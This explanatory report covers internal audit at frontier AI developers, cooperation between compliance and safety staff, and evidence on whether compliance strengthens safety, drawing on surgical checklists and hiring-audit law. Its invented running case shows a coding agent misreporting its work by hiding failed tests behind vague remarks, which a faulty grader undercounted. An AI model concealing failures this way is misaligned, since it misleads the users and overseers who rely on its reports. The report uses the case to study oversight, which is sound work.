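The finding on internal audit still seems relevant. Anthropic now promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy but doesn't assign them to an independent audit team. OpenAI's newer legal framework includes ongoing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment at least once a year. These checks are useful, but if the legal department runs them, they are second-line work rather than an independent audit.

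### How a developer could set up internal audit

Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that an internal audit team could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that audits slow other work down, that senior managers can gain too much influence over the auditors, and that results depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

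A developer that sets up an internal audit function would have to decide what its auditors examine, who they are, how often they work and what they can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for each choice, based on professional standards and experience in other industries, not on tests at AI developers.

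#### What to audit

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and whether safeguards work | High | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who oversees them | Low | Most slowly |

In the biological weapons filter example, a governance audit would check who tested the filter and whether leaders saw the results. A system audit would check whether the filter was running and whether anyone responded to its alerts. Only a model audit would try to get forbidden questions past it.

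Model audits therefore give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. They are also the most expensive of the three because they need scarce specialists and secure access to the model, and they can delay a release. Their findings go out of date fastest because attackers invent new methods and developers change their models. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major releases at about 110 days, so a developer would release about three more models before the next yearly audit.

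Governance audits are cheaper and stay relevant for longer, but they can miss serious technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-response policies, but it failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then exploited. A system audit might have found them. At an AI developer, though, a system audit could show whether staff would notice an attack on the filter, but not how often such attacks succeed.

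Combining audits at all three levels would give the fullest picture. It would also cost the most, although auditors could share some evidence and planning between levels.

#### Who does the work

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors would know the company well and could examine sensitive material without sending it elsewhere. But outsiders might trust their conclusions less.

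Auditors with enough technical knowledge are also hard to find. A developer could recruit them from its safety team, but Gomez and colleagues warn that people who audit controls they recently helped design may not be independent. They recommend a cooling-off period, so that someone who built a filter could not audit it a month later.

An outside firm could start quickly and would seem more independent. But it would need access to closely guarded information and might know little about how the developer really works. A firm that also sold consulting services to the developer would have a conflict of interest.

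Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists when needed. The specialists could help with difficult technical questions, while company staff handled the most secret material. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Between 2018 and 2024, for example, the British bank Monzo went from outsourcing its internal audit to doing most of it in-house.

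#### How often to audit

Annual audits of high-risk areas are normal in other industries, and they suit governance because decision-making structures change slowly. Model safeguards need more frequent checks, but frequent audits take up the time of the staff who work on making the models safer. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after a serious incident.

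A developer could also order a short review when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required approval. These reviews usually take six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit but between a third and a half of the average time between major releases.

Software can check some controls continuously, for example by testing whether a system is still recording who has access to a model. This gives earlier warning and saves staff from collecting evidence by hand. But the software is expensive to set up, and someone has to audit it.

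#### What auditors can see

Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to the information they need. At an AI developer, that could include a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each additional person with access makes the weights a little easier to steal, and a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Restricting auditors' access makes an audit less useful. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends to do, and written procedures show how a control should work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff use the control, and technical evidence such as logs and test results to check a model's behaviour directly.

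A company can give auditors partial access to sensitive material by letting them examine it in a secure room, for a limited time, while the company records what they do. If even this is too risky, Gomez and colleagues say auditors should offer the board only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

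## How do compliance and safety staff work together?

Compliance staff rely on safety researchers for most of what they write about a model, and researchers rely on compliance staff to get results to people who can act on them. Working together is hardest when a result turns out to be wrong, because someone then has to correct every document and decision based on it.

### The path of one finding

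This invented case continues the example of the payroll company's coding agent. After retraining, the agent hid failed tests in 12 of 400 transcripts, or 3 per cent. This was below the developer's 5 per cent limit, so the developer released the agent and published the figure.

Two months later, nine days before the release of a new version, a researcher rereads the transcripts and finds that the automatic grader accepted almost any hint of trouble as an honest report. In 28 of the transcripts that passed, the agent had written only that "further checks may be useful" after its tests failed. Counting these, the agent hid the failure in 40 of 400 transcripts, or 10 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 13 per cent). The same grader produced the 15 per cent figure from before the retraining, so that figure is probably too low as well, and nobody knows how much the retraining helped.

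At least six groups of people now need to hear about it:

| Who needs to hear | What they should do | How the finding could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the evaluation team | Withdraw the 3 per cent figure, correct the grader and regrade both sets of transcripts | The team corrects the grader for the next model and tells nobody else |
| Compliance officer and the risk's owner | Change the risk register to show a weaker control and a residual risk above the limit | The register contains only "test passed", so nobody connects the new figure with it |
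| People who approve releases | Postpone the new version, add a safeguard, or accept the risk and give reasons | A manager with a deadline calls it a "measurement issue" and leaves it off the agenda |
| Editor of the public model report | Publish the new figure with the date and reason for the correction | Nobody is responsible for the report after launch |
| Lawyers | Check customer contracts and incident-reporting laws | They hear about a "grader bug" and don't realise that a published figure is wrong |
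| Customers | Rerun the agent's tests on their own servers | The developer corrects a web page without telling them |

The finding could easily stay within the evaluation team. A researcher sees a faulty grader as a technical problem and considers the job finished once the grader works. The researcher may not know that a compliance officer copied the old figure into the register or that a salesperson put it in a contract.

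The people who approve releases could also decide to raise the limit from 5 to 10 per cent. That might be reasonable if customers check the agent's work anyway, but the record should show that the approvers changed the limit after seeing the result.

The lawyers would probably conclude that California's SB 53 doesn't require an incident report, because false reports to customers don't fit any of its four kinds of critical safety incident. They would have to check more carefully if the agent had concealed failures in the developer's own monitoring software. They should also record when the researcher found the fault, since legal deadlines can run from that day.

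### Working arrangements

A shared record for each evaluation would prevent several of these losses. It would list the result, the version tested and every document that uses the figure, so that a correction reaches all of them. Sharing reports widely also helps, because the people who ran a test may notice if a report misstates it. Anthropic promises to share its Risk Reports, with minimal redactions, with all staff who have regular clearance.

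Many companies add AI questions to a form they already use. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist described how a company had repeatedly rejected a separate fairness checklist. Every product team there already had to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so the data scientist's team added fairness questions to that form. The *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists adding AI questions to privacy assessments as a common example of current practice. This approach takes little extra work, and product teams can't easily avoid it. But the data scientist doubted that it could last without more resources, and a privacy form may leave little room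 for risks unrelated to personal data.

Evaluation results often need two versions, one for other researchers and one for compliance staff and executives. In an invented example, the first might read, "The grader caught 12 of 40 hidden failures. The corrected rate is 10 per cent (interval 7 to 13, n = 400)." The second might read, "The agent hides failed tests about one time in ten, which is twice our limit. This replaces the 3 per cent figure we published. We need a decision on the new version by Thursday." Both should link to the same data, or they may become inconsistent.

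Companies can also put technical staff in compliance teams, or compliance staff in technical ones. The best evidence that employers want people with both kinds of expertise comes from job adverts. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 American adverts for privacy jobs and found AI-related language in 51 per cent. Employers often wanted technical knowledge, regulatory expertise and interpersonal skills in the same person. But these adverts were for privacy jobs and show only what employers hope for, so they are weak evidence of whether frontier developers place safety researchers in their compliance teams.

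In a joint release review, both groups examine the evidence before a launch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff and found that companies often set up steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a publicly documented example at a frontier developer. The review would catch the faulty grader only if someone raised it, so it helps to ask at each meeting whether anyone has lost confidence in a result since the last one.

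### Turning a legal requirement into a test

Someone also has to work out what a law means for a particular product. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on learning from the EU AI Act, describes technical teams designing tests based on their knowledge of the system, while legal teams review requirements based on their reading of the law. Communication between the teams is worst where they have to combine this work.

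*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a small AI startup in Germany with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, its AI Governance Officer, extracted 14 requirements from the AI Act and checked them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, eight colleagues spent 90 minutes listing what they already did about each requirement, suggesting what else to do, and ranking the suggestions by impact and effort. The company then turned the results into tickets in the software it used to plan ordinary development work.

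For example, Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The engineers already wanted better logs to investigate customers' complaints, so they installed one tool for both compliance and investigations. For other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI, an audit found that the product already complied and the company only had to document it.

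The team was much less enthusiastic about technical documentation and formal risk management, which it ranked as high effort and low impact. Developers thought these mainly served auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that staff are likely to treat a requirement superficially unless they can see how it helps users or improves the product.

The study is small, and one of its two authors was responsible for the programme it assessed, although an outside facilitator also took notes. The company's products weren't high-risk under the Act, so nobody faced a penalty for mistakes. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

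Software can take over some of this work. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns requirements of the AI Act into tests that run before each deployment and produce evidence labelled with the relevant article. For the coding agent, such a test could block any version that hid more than 5 per cent of failures. But it would have relied on the same faulty grader, measured 3 per cent and let the agent through, so someone who understands the test still has to check it.

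### What interview studies found

Much of the research on cooperation between these groups is about "responsible AI", a broad term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and similar issues. It provides only indirect evidence about staff who test models for catastrophic risks, because those staff may have more influence.

The earliest studies describe work that depended on volunteers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly held in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Their organisations usually acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. One interviewee said that when new problems came up, colleagues asked whose job it was to deal with them.

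*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Participants thought a checklist could give individual advocates for fairness more support, but only if it fitted their team's existing work and the company's culture backed it. Madaio and colleagues note that in aviation, manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted, and pilots skipped or combined items they considered redundant. They suggest structural engineering as a better model for AI, because structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks.

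By 2022, many companies had hired staff for this work, but those staff often lacked authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly and agreed with the ethics staff's aims, but product managers controlled time and money, so the ethics staff had to rely on persuasion. Some avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made persuasion harder by breaking up the relationships it depended on.

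Conditions have improved since then. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, routine tests and formal policies. Some companies count good documentation in performance assessments. However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that staff lacked the necessary expertise. Because 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, they show what staff experience better than which arrangements work.

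Giving staff better forms may not be enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an attempt to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on 11 governance and project meetings in 2023, the researchers concluded that the larger problem was that staff were disconnected from these tools and resisted using them.

*At a Glance AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Casovan and Jones, 2025) reports that 77 per cent of organisations in IAPP's survey were working on AI governance. However, Treasury & Risk (2025) reports that 49 per cent of participants in the same survey said their organisation lacked understanding of its AI compliance obligations.

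### Recurring frictions

#### Different vocabularies

Some misunderstandings come from words that the two groups use differently. A researcher who calls an improvement "significant" means that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a lawyer may think it means the improvement is large enough to matter. In a 2023 study, Deng and colleagues describe a data scientist who worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained each fairness measure with a healthcare scenario.

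A glossary can't settle questions that have no agreed answer. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed gave engineers a fairness tool. The engineers wanted to know what score they needed to pass, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent, but there was often no legal standard to give them.

#### Release deadlines

Problems found late in development are more likely to delay a launch. If the researcher had found the faulty grader in the first week, the team could have corrected it without delaying anything. With nine days left, regrading the transcripts and retraining the agent could mean missing the launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams at frontier developers to narrow their work or approve a model too early so that it meets its release date.

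Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when major changes were hardest. Consulting them earlier would help, but some failures appear only in a finished model, so release schedules also need spare time to deal with problems found late.

#### Legal caution about written doubts

A company may have to hand over internal messages in a lawsuit. If a researcher writes that the 3 per cent figure is "misleading" and the company leaves it online for another month, the message could help a customer prove that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask the researcher to discuss such concerns by phone.

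That advice may reduce the company's legal risk in the short term, but it makes the finding easier to lose. The compliance officer can't add a phone call to the risk register, and someone who joins the evaluation team next year won't know about it. In the United States, a company can often keep requests for legal advice confidential, but if it sends all technical doubts through its lawyers, the engineers who need to know about them may never hear.

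A better rule is to record what the researcher observed, what remains uncertain, and who will investigate by when, without guessing about legal liability. This record can also help the company by showing that staff found the error and acted on it.

There is little public evidence on how often lawyers discourage employees from putting doubts in writing, partly because employees may not feel free to talk about it. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

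#### Unequal status and pay

Engineers who build products usually have an advantage over colleagues who might delay them. Companies often reward staff for launches and for metrics such as revenue or user numbers, while harms that never happened are hard to count. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams were often badly understaffed and that companies assigned engineers to core model development first. Policy and user-research jobs were especially insecure.

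Evidence on pay is mostly indirect. The volunteers that Rakova and colleagues interviewed received nothing extra for their work and sometimes struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. Explaining one group to another also tends to go unnoticed. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, one participant's coworkers expected a single workshop to settle questions about fairness permanently.

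At a frontier developer, a well-known safety researcher may have more influence than a compliance officer. The researcher may see the officer's questions as paperwork, even when the officer is the only person who has noticed that a published number is out of date.

#### Few people know both fields

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation that takes advanced legal and technical knowledge to write. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes this combination as rare among software developers and legal professionals. The paper tests a tool that drafts requirements from a system's documents, but it doesn't replace a legal expert.

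Privacy teams, which often take on this work, are also shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 people who work in privacy and found that the median team had five members, down from eight a year earlier. Technical roles were particularly short of staff. If only one of those five understands both the law and the tests, the company can lose its link between compliance and safety staff when that person resigns.

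### Channels for disagreement

If the release manager leaves the faulty grader off the agenda, the researcher should first be able to take the matter to whoever approves the release and have the objection recorded with the decision. Most disputes are about judgement, such as whether 10 per cent is acceptable, and treating them as misconduct would make people defensive. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop after their interviews, and its recommendations went further, including a veto for staff at several levels. A veto could stop a bad release, but it could also let one mistaken person block a good one, so a company would need a quick way to review vetoes.

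Anonymous channels are more useful when a manager has broken a rule or ignored an objection. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to investigate reports of noncompliance promptly, document its findings and protect the people who made them from retaliation. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board and may also tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use agreements against criticising the company (non-disparagement agreements) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

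Anonymity is weak protection for specialists. If only three people understand a grader, a manager can easily guess which of them reported a problem with it. Retaliation can also be hard to recognise, because a company can move someone to a less important project during a reorganisation and give an ordinary reason. It helps if someone outside the reporter's management chain checks how the reporter's job changes in the year after the report.

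SB 53's whistleblower rules probably wouldn't protect the researcher for objecting to a limit of 10 per cent for a coding agent, but they might if the researcher reported that the company knowingly kept a false figure in its account of how it manages catastrophic risk.

Whistleblowers can suffer personally even when the law protects them. A man who had started the AI ethics work at one company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to become the whistleblower, with no protections, if something went wrong near a launch.

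### Organisations with no safety researchers

The payroll company can't retrain the agent or inspect the developer's grader, but it can ask for evidence. Before it signs or renews the contract, its compliance officer could ask the developer:

- Which version did you test, and is it the one we will use?
- How many trials did you run, and how many failed?
- Who or what graded the results, and how did you check the grading?
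- Which failures do you already know about?
- Will you tell us if you correct a result or change the model?

A question about grading might have led the developer to find its mistake sooner. A promise to pass on corrections matters just as much, and the company should put it in the contract with a deadline, such as five working days. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get this from a large developer, but it can still treat a refusal to answer as a reason to limit what it uses the agent for.

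The company can also test the agent on its own work. Suppose its programmers collect 60 past tasks in which the software's tests failed, ask the agent to summarise each one, and read the summaries. At five minutes each, this takes five hours. If the agent hides failures 3 per cent of the time, they should expect to find about two cases, and at 10 per cent, about six. If they found six, the company would have a rough estimate for its own work, though this wouldn't prove the developer's figure wrong, since the company's tasks may be harder. The programmers should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

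Staff need an easy way to report failures, and someone has to read the reports. Good logs make the reports much more useful. An engineer at the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied said that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, but "now we can trace exactly what happened". The payroll company should report serious failures to the developer, with the log and the version number, and add them to its own risk register. Companies that build products on general-purpose models in the EU can also use the European Commission's reporting channel.

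All this assumes that the company knows which AI systems its staff use. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 90 per cent of respondents believed employees in their organisation were using AI, and it found gaps in policy, incident response and training. A sensible first step is therefore to list the tools in use and name a person responsible for each. If a tool's supplier provides little evidence and its failures would be serious, that person can restrict its use, for example by keeping the coding agent away from the code that calculates pay.

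## Does compliance work strengthen or displace safety work?

A safety researcher who spends a morning on a customer's compliance questionnaire has less time to test the model. But the company may employ the researcher only because customers and regulators ask such questions. People who study building sites, factories and hospitals have argued about this trade-off for decades, and most of the good evidence comes from their fields.

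### The case that it displaces safety work

Compliance work most obviously displaces safety work by taking up experts' time. Suppose the developer of the payroll company's coding agent has four researchers who run evaluations, and each year 200 customers send a questionnaire that takes one researcher six hours to answer. The total is 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one researcher's working year, and much of it goes on writing the same answers on different forms. If 150 of those customers accepted a certificate instead, and getting it took 100 hours of the researchers' time, the total would fall to 400 hours.

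Compliance can also change what people count as an achievement. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organisation does to manage safety ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. Because an organisation can rarely prove that it prevented an injury, it offers proof of its activities instead, such as training records.

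Rae and Provan's term "safety work" covers technical research as well as compliance. A developer can easily prove that it ran 40 evaluations but may be unable to show that any of them prevented harm. Even a statistically sound evaluation is only for show if nobody would change a decision because of it.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative work and on demonstrating safety to others. They often couldn't state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over the safety professionals' advice. These findings describe how safety professionals spend their time, so they can't show whether more people got hurt as a result.

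Safety activities can also provide assurance that the facts don't justify, which Rae and Alexander (2017) call "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. The Nimrod safety case and the coding agent's test with the faulty grader both fit this description. If the developer had published no figure, the payroll company might have watched the agent more closely.

Rae and Provan argue that organisations still need safety work that prevents no injuries, because without it they couldn't convince others that they were doing enough for safety, and so couldn't carry on their main business. A company therefore has a good reason to do this work even though it gives outsiders no reason to feel safer.

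### Safety clutter

Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operations safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, review earlier work that identified three causes, each of which could easily arise at an AI company:

- Duplication means doing the same job several times. For example, a team might copy one test result by hand into a risk register, a customer questionnaire and a public report.
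- Generalisation means applying a rule where it isn't relevant. A team that uses a chatbot to tidy spreadsheets might have to complete the biological weapons assessment written for new frontier models.
- Over-specification means adding needless detail. An instruction to read some of the failed transcripts might grow into a 12-page procedure with a form for each transcript.

Clutter accumulates because adding a task is easier than removing one. An incident or a new customer often prompts a company to add a check, but little prompts it to ask which checks it no longer needs. A manager who removes a check also risks being blamed if something later goes wrong.

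Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and observed work at 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter is usually waste within an activity, so calling the whole activity clutter can be a mistake. Some tasks have no value however well people do them, while others are useful in principle but too long, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to use. The biological weapons assessment is essential for a frontier model but wastes the spreadsheet team's time, so the company should keep the rule that requires it and narrow its scope.

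Clutter clearly takes up time and attention, but how much harm it causes is unknown. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed to establish whether it directly causes serious injuries or deaths.

### Two ways rules lose touch with results

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes two forms of decoupling, in which an organisation's rules become disconnected from what it achieves.

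Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. xAI did this when it committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation.

In means–ends decoupling, an organisation follows a policy, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. Anthropic's test of whether a model admits to being an AI shows how this could happen. Mythos 5 almost always passed the original test but did far worse on a harder version. If a contract had required the original test every quarter, Anthropic could have complied without anyone discovering the weakness.

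Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is the more common and more serious of the two. When organisations try to monitor activities whose effects are unclear, they become more complicated, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. Critics of AI compliance fear something similar.

Stricter enforcement against companies that ignore their policies can make means–ends decoupling worse. Wijen (2014) argues this about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fish and timber, in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*. Outsiders find it hard to see what the companies do or what effect it has, so standard-setters choose concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives that make cheating difficult. Those rules leave companies little freedom to deal with complex causes or local conditions.

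An AI regulator would face a similar choice. It could make every developer run the same 500 test questions. Compliance would be easy to check, but developers could train their models on the questions, and the test would soon go out of date. It could instead let developers design their own tests, which could keep up with new dangers, but developers could also choose easy tests. California's SB 53 is closer to the second approach, since developers write their own frameworks.

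Wijen thinks regulators can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging companies to adopt the goals as their own, and writing special rules for particular settings. The argument is theoretical, and Wijen reports that studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether sustainability standards improve results.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

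New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software shows how both kinds of decoupling can occur under a single rule. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool, although the employer might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

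*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for required audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each less than 5 per cent of the total.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have a lot of discretion in judging whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, considers its tool exempt or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

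Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them. An employer that published an audit could attract more scrutiny than one that didn't.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Candidates who don't know an employer is using the software are unlikely to complain about it. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

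### The case that it strengthens safety work

Safety staff without legal backing have to persuade the people who control the money, as the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to. If the law requires an evaluation, a manager who refuses to pay for it has to explain to the company's lawyers why the company won't meet a legal duty. Safety staff can also cite the EU code's commitment on resources when they argue for a proper budget.

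Legal deadlines also protect work that a busy company might postpone. Under SB 53, a large developer has to send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The default schedule is every three months, though the developer can choose another reasonable one by telling the state in writing. When a summary is due, someone has to gather the evidence, even if a product launch falls in the same month. The law also gives some protection to staff who report a serious danger. If the company wants to weaken its framework, it has to publish its reasons, which gives employees who disagree a chance to challenge them.

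Supporters also point to companies that lacked such discipline. The *Q&A* (2024) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, discusses IST's study of 11 compliance failures, including the bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers and the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos. Lehman rewarded risky investments, and Theranos didn't test its technology properly. IST argues that a culture of compliance helps to stop companies cutting corners like this.

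But a study that looks only at failures can't show how much compliance helps. Some companies with strong compliance departments have presumably failed too, and some with weak ones have survived. The studies of workplace safety certificates discussed earlier are better evidence, because they compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones.

#### Have the new AI laws changed what developers do?

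The clearest effect so far is on what developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published their separate compliance documents only after California enacted SB 53.

It is harder to show that the laws led to more testing or more safety staff. A developer that already tested its models for hacking ability could describe the same tests in a new document. The 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 did so before SB 53 took effect, and Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers therefore did some important safety work before California could penalise them for breaking their frameworks, although they may have been preparing for regulation.

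Researchers could in principle compare developers just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold, but there are so few frontier developers, and they differ so much, that the results would probably not be convincing.

### What happened when hospitals adopted checklists

Surgery is a better test because hospitals count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they check the patient's identity and whether he or she has had any antibiotics needed to prevent infection.

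*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight pilot hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists, and *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found no statistically significant improvement.

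| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither study assigned the checklist at random. Haynes and colleagues decided this wasn't practical because staff in one operating room would have picked up habits from colleagues in another.

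#### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the Ontario study was too small to detect a real benefit. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande points out that the study covered only three months on each side of the change and included many operations that almost never kill anyone, such as eye surgery. Gawande helped develop the checklist and co-authored the original study, but his point is sound. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in three months.

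The sample size can't explain the whole difference, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. A moderate benefit is possible, but a reduction of nearly half, like the one in the pilot hospitals, is very unlikely.

Another explanation is that many Ontario surgeons didn't really use the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, who thought true compliance was much lower than the 98 per cent hospitals reported. He also noted that 90 per cent of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had used a standard version unchanged, which suggested to him that staff hadn't worked together to adapt it. According to Gawande, Ontario's programme involved no team training and didn't track whether staff used the checklist.

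A later Danish study shows how far records can differ from practice. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared medical records with video recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. According to the records, staff completed 89 per cent of the checklist items, but the researchers counted only 47 per cent as completed in the videos. They counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Even so, an auditor who relied on the records would have badly misjudged what happened in the operating room.

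Ontario may also have had less room to improve. AHRQ, an American health research agency, notes that Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were similar to the rates that earlier studies found after checklists were introduced. Checklists may do little where complications are already uncommon.

Finally, the pilot study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and staff may have improved because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the main result, but staff could have known about the study even when no observer was present.

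#### What changed inside the pilot hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps. At one of the poorer hospitals, no patient received all six, either before or after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Most of the benefit there probably came from one step, giving antibiotics correctly, which doctors already knew to be effective.

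At one of the richer hospitals, staff completed all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, which the six steps can't explain. The checklist also required staff to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which none of the eight hospitals had done formally before, so better teamwork may have helped. The improvement may also have been unrelated to the checklist.

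Other programmes had better results than Ontario's when they put more effort into changing how staff worked. Gawande cites a programme at 74 American veterans' hospitals that trained whole surgical teams and reduced deaths by 18 per cent compared with other hospitals. In Scotland, where every hospital had a local champion for the checklist and several years of support, surgical death rates stayed the same for three years and then began to fall.

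However, training doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, includes one American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. The programme's infection rate after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but its overall death rate didn't fall.

### When each outcome is more likely

Compliance work is most likely to improve safety when it makes people take a step that already works. Antibiotics prevented infections before anyone put them on a checklist, and the checklist made staff more likely to give them on time. In software, rerunning tests on a machine that the coding agent can't alter is a similar step. A rule that developers must "assess deception" is much less certain to help, because researchers still disagree about how to do it. It could lead developers to fund useful research, but it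 could also lead them to fill in a standard form without learning anything.

It also matters whether anyone checks the work itself. In Copenhagen, the records looked much better than the videos. In Gujarat, factory audits became more accurate after Duflo and colleagues arranged for engineers to repeat some of the measurements. An AI regulator could do the same by having outside experts rerun a few of a developer's evaluations, chosen at random. This would take some of the developer's researchers' time, but it would give them a reason to spend the rest on tests that can withstand scrutiny.

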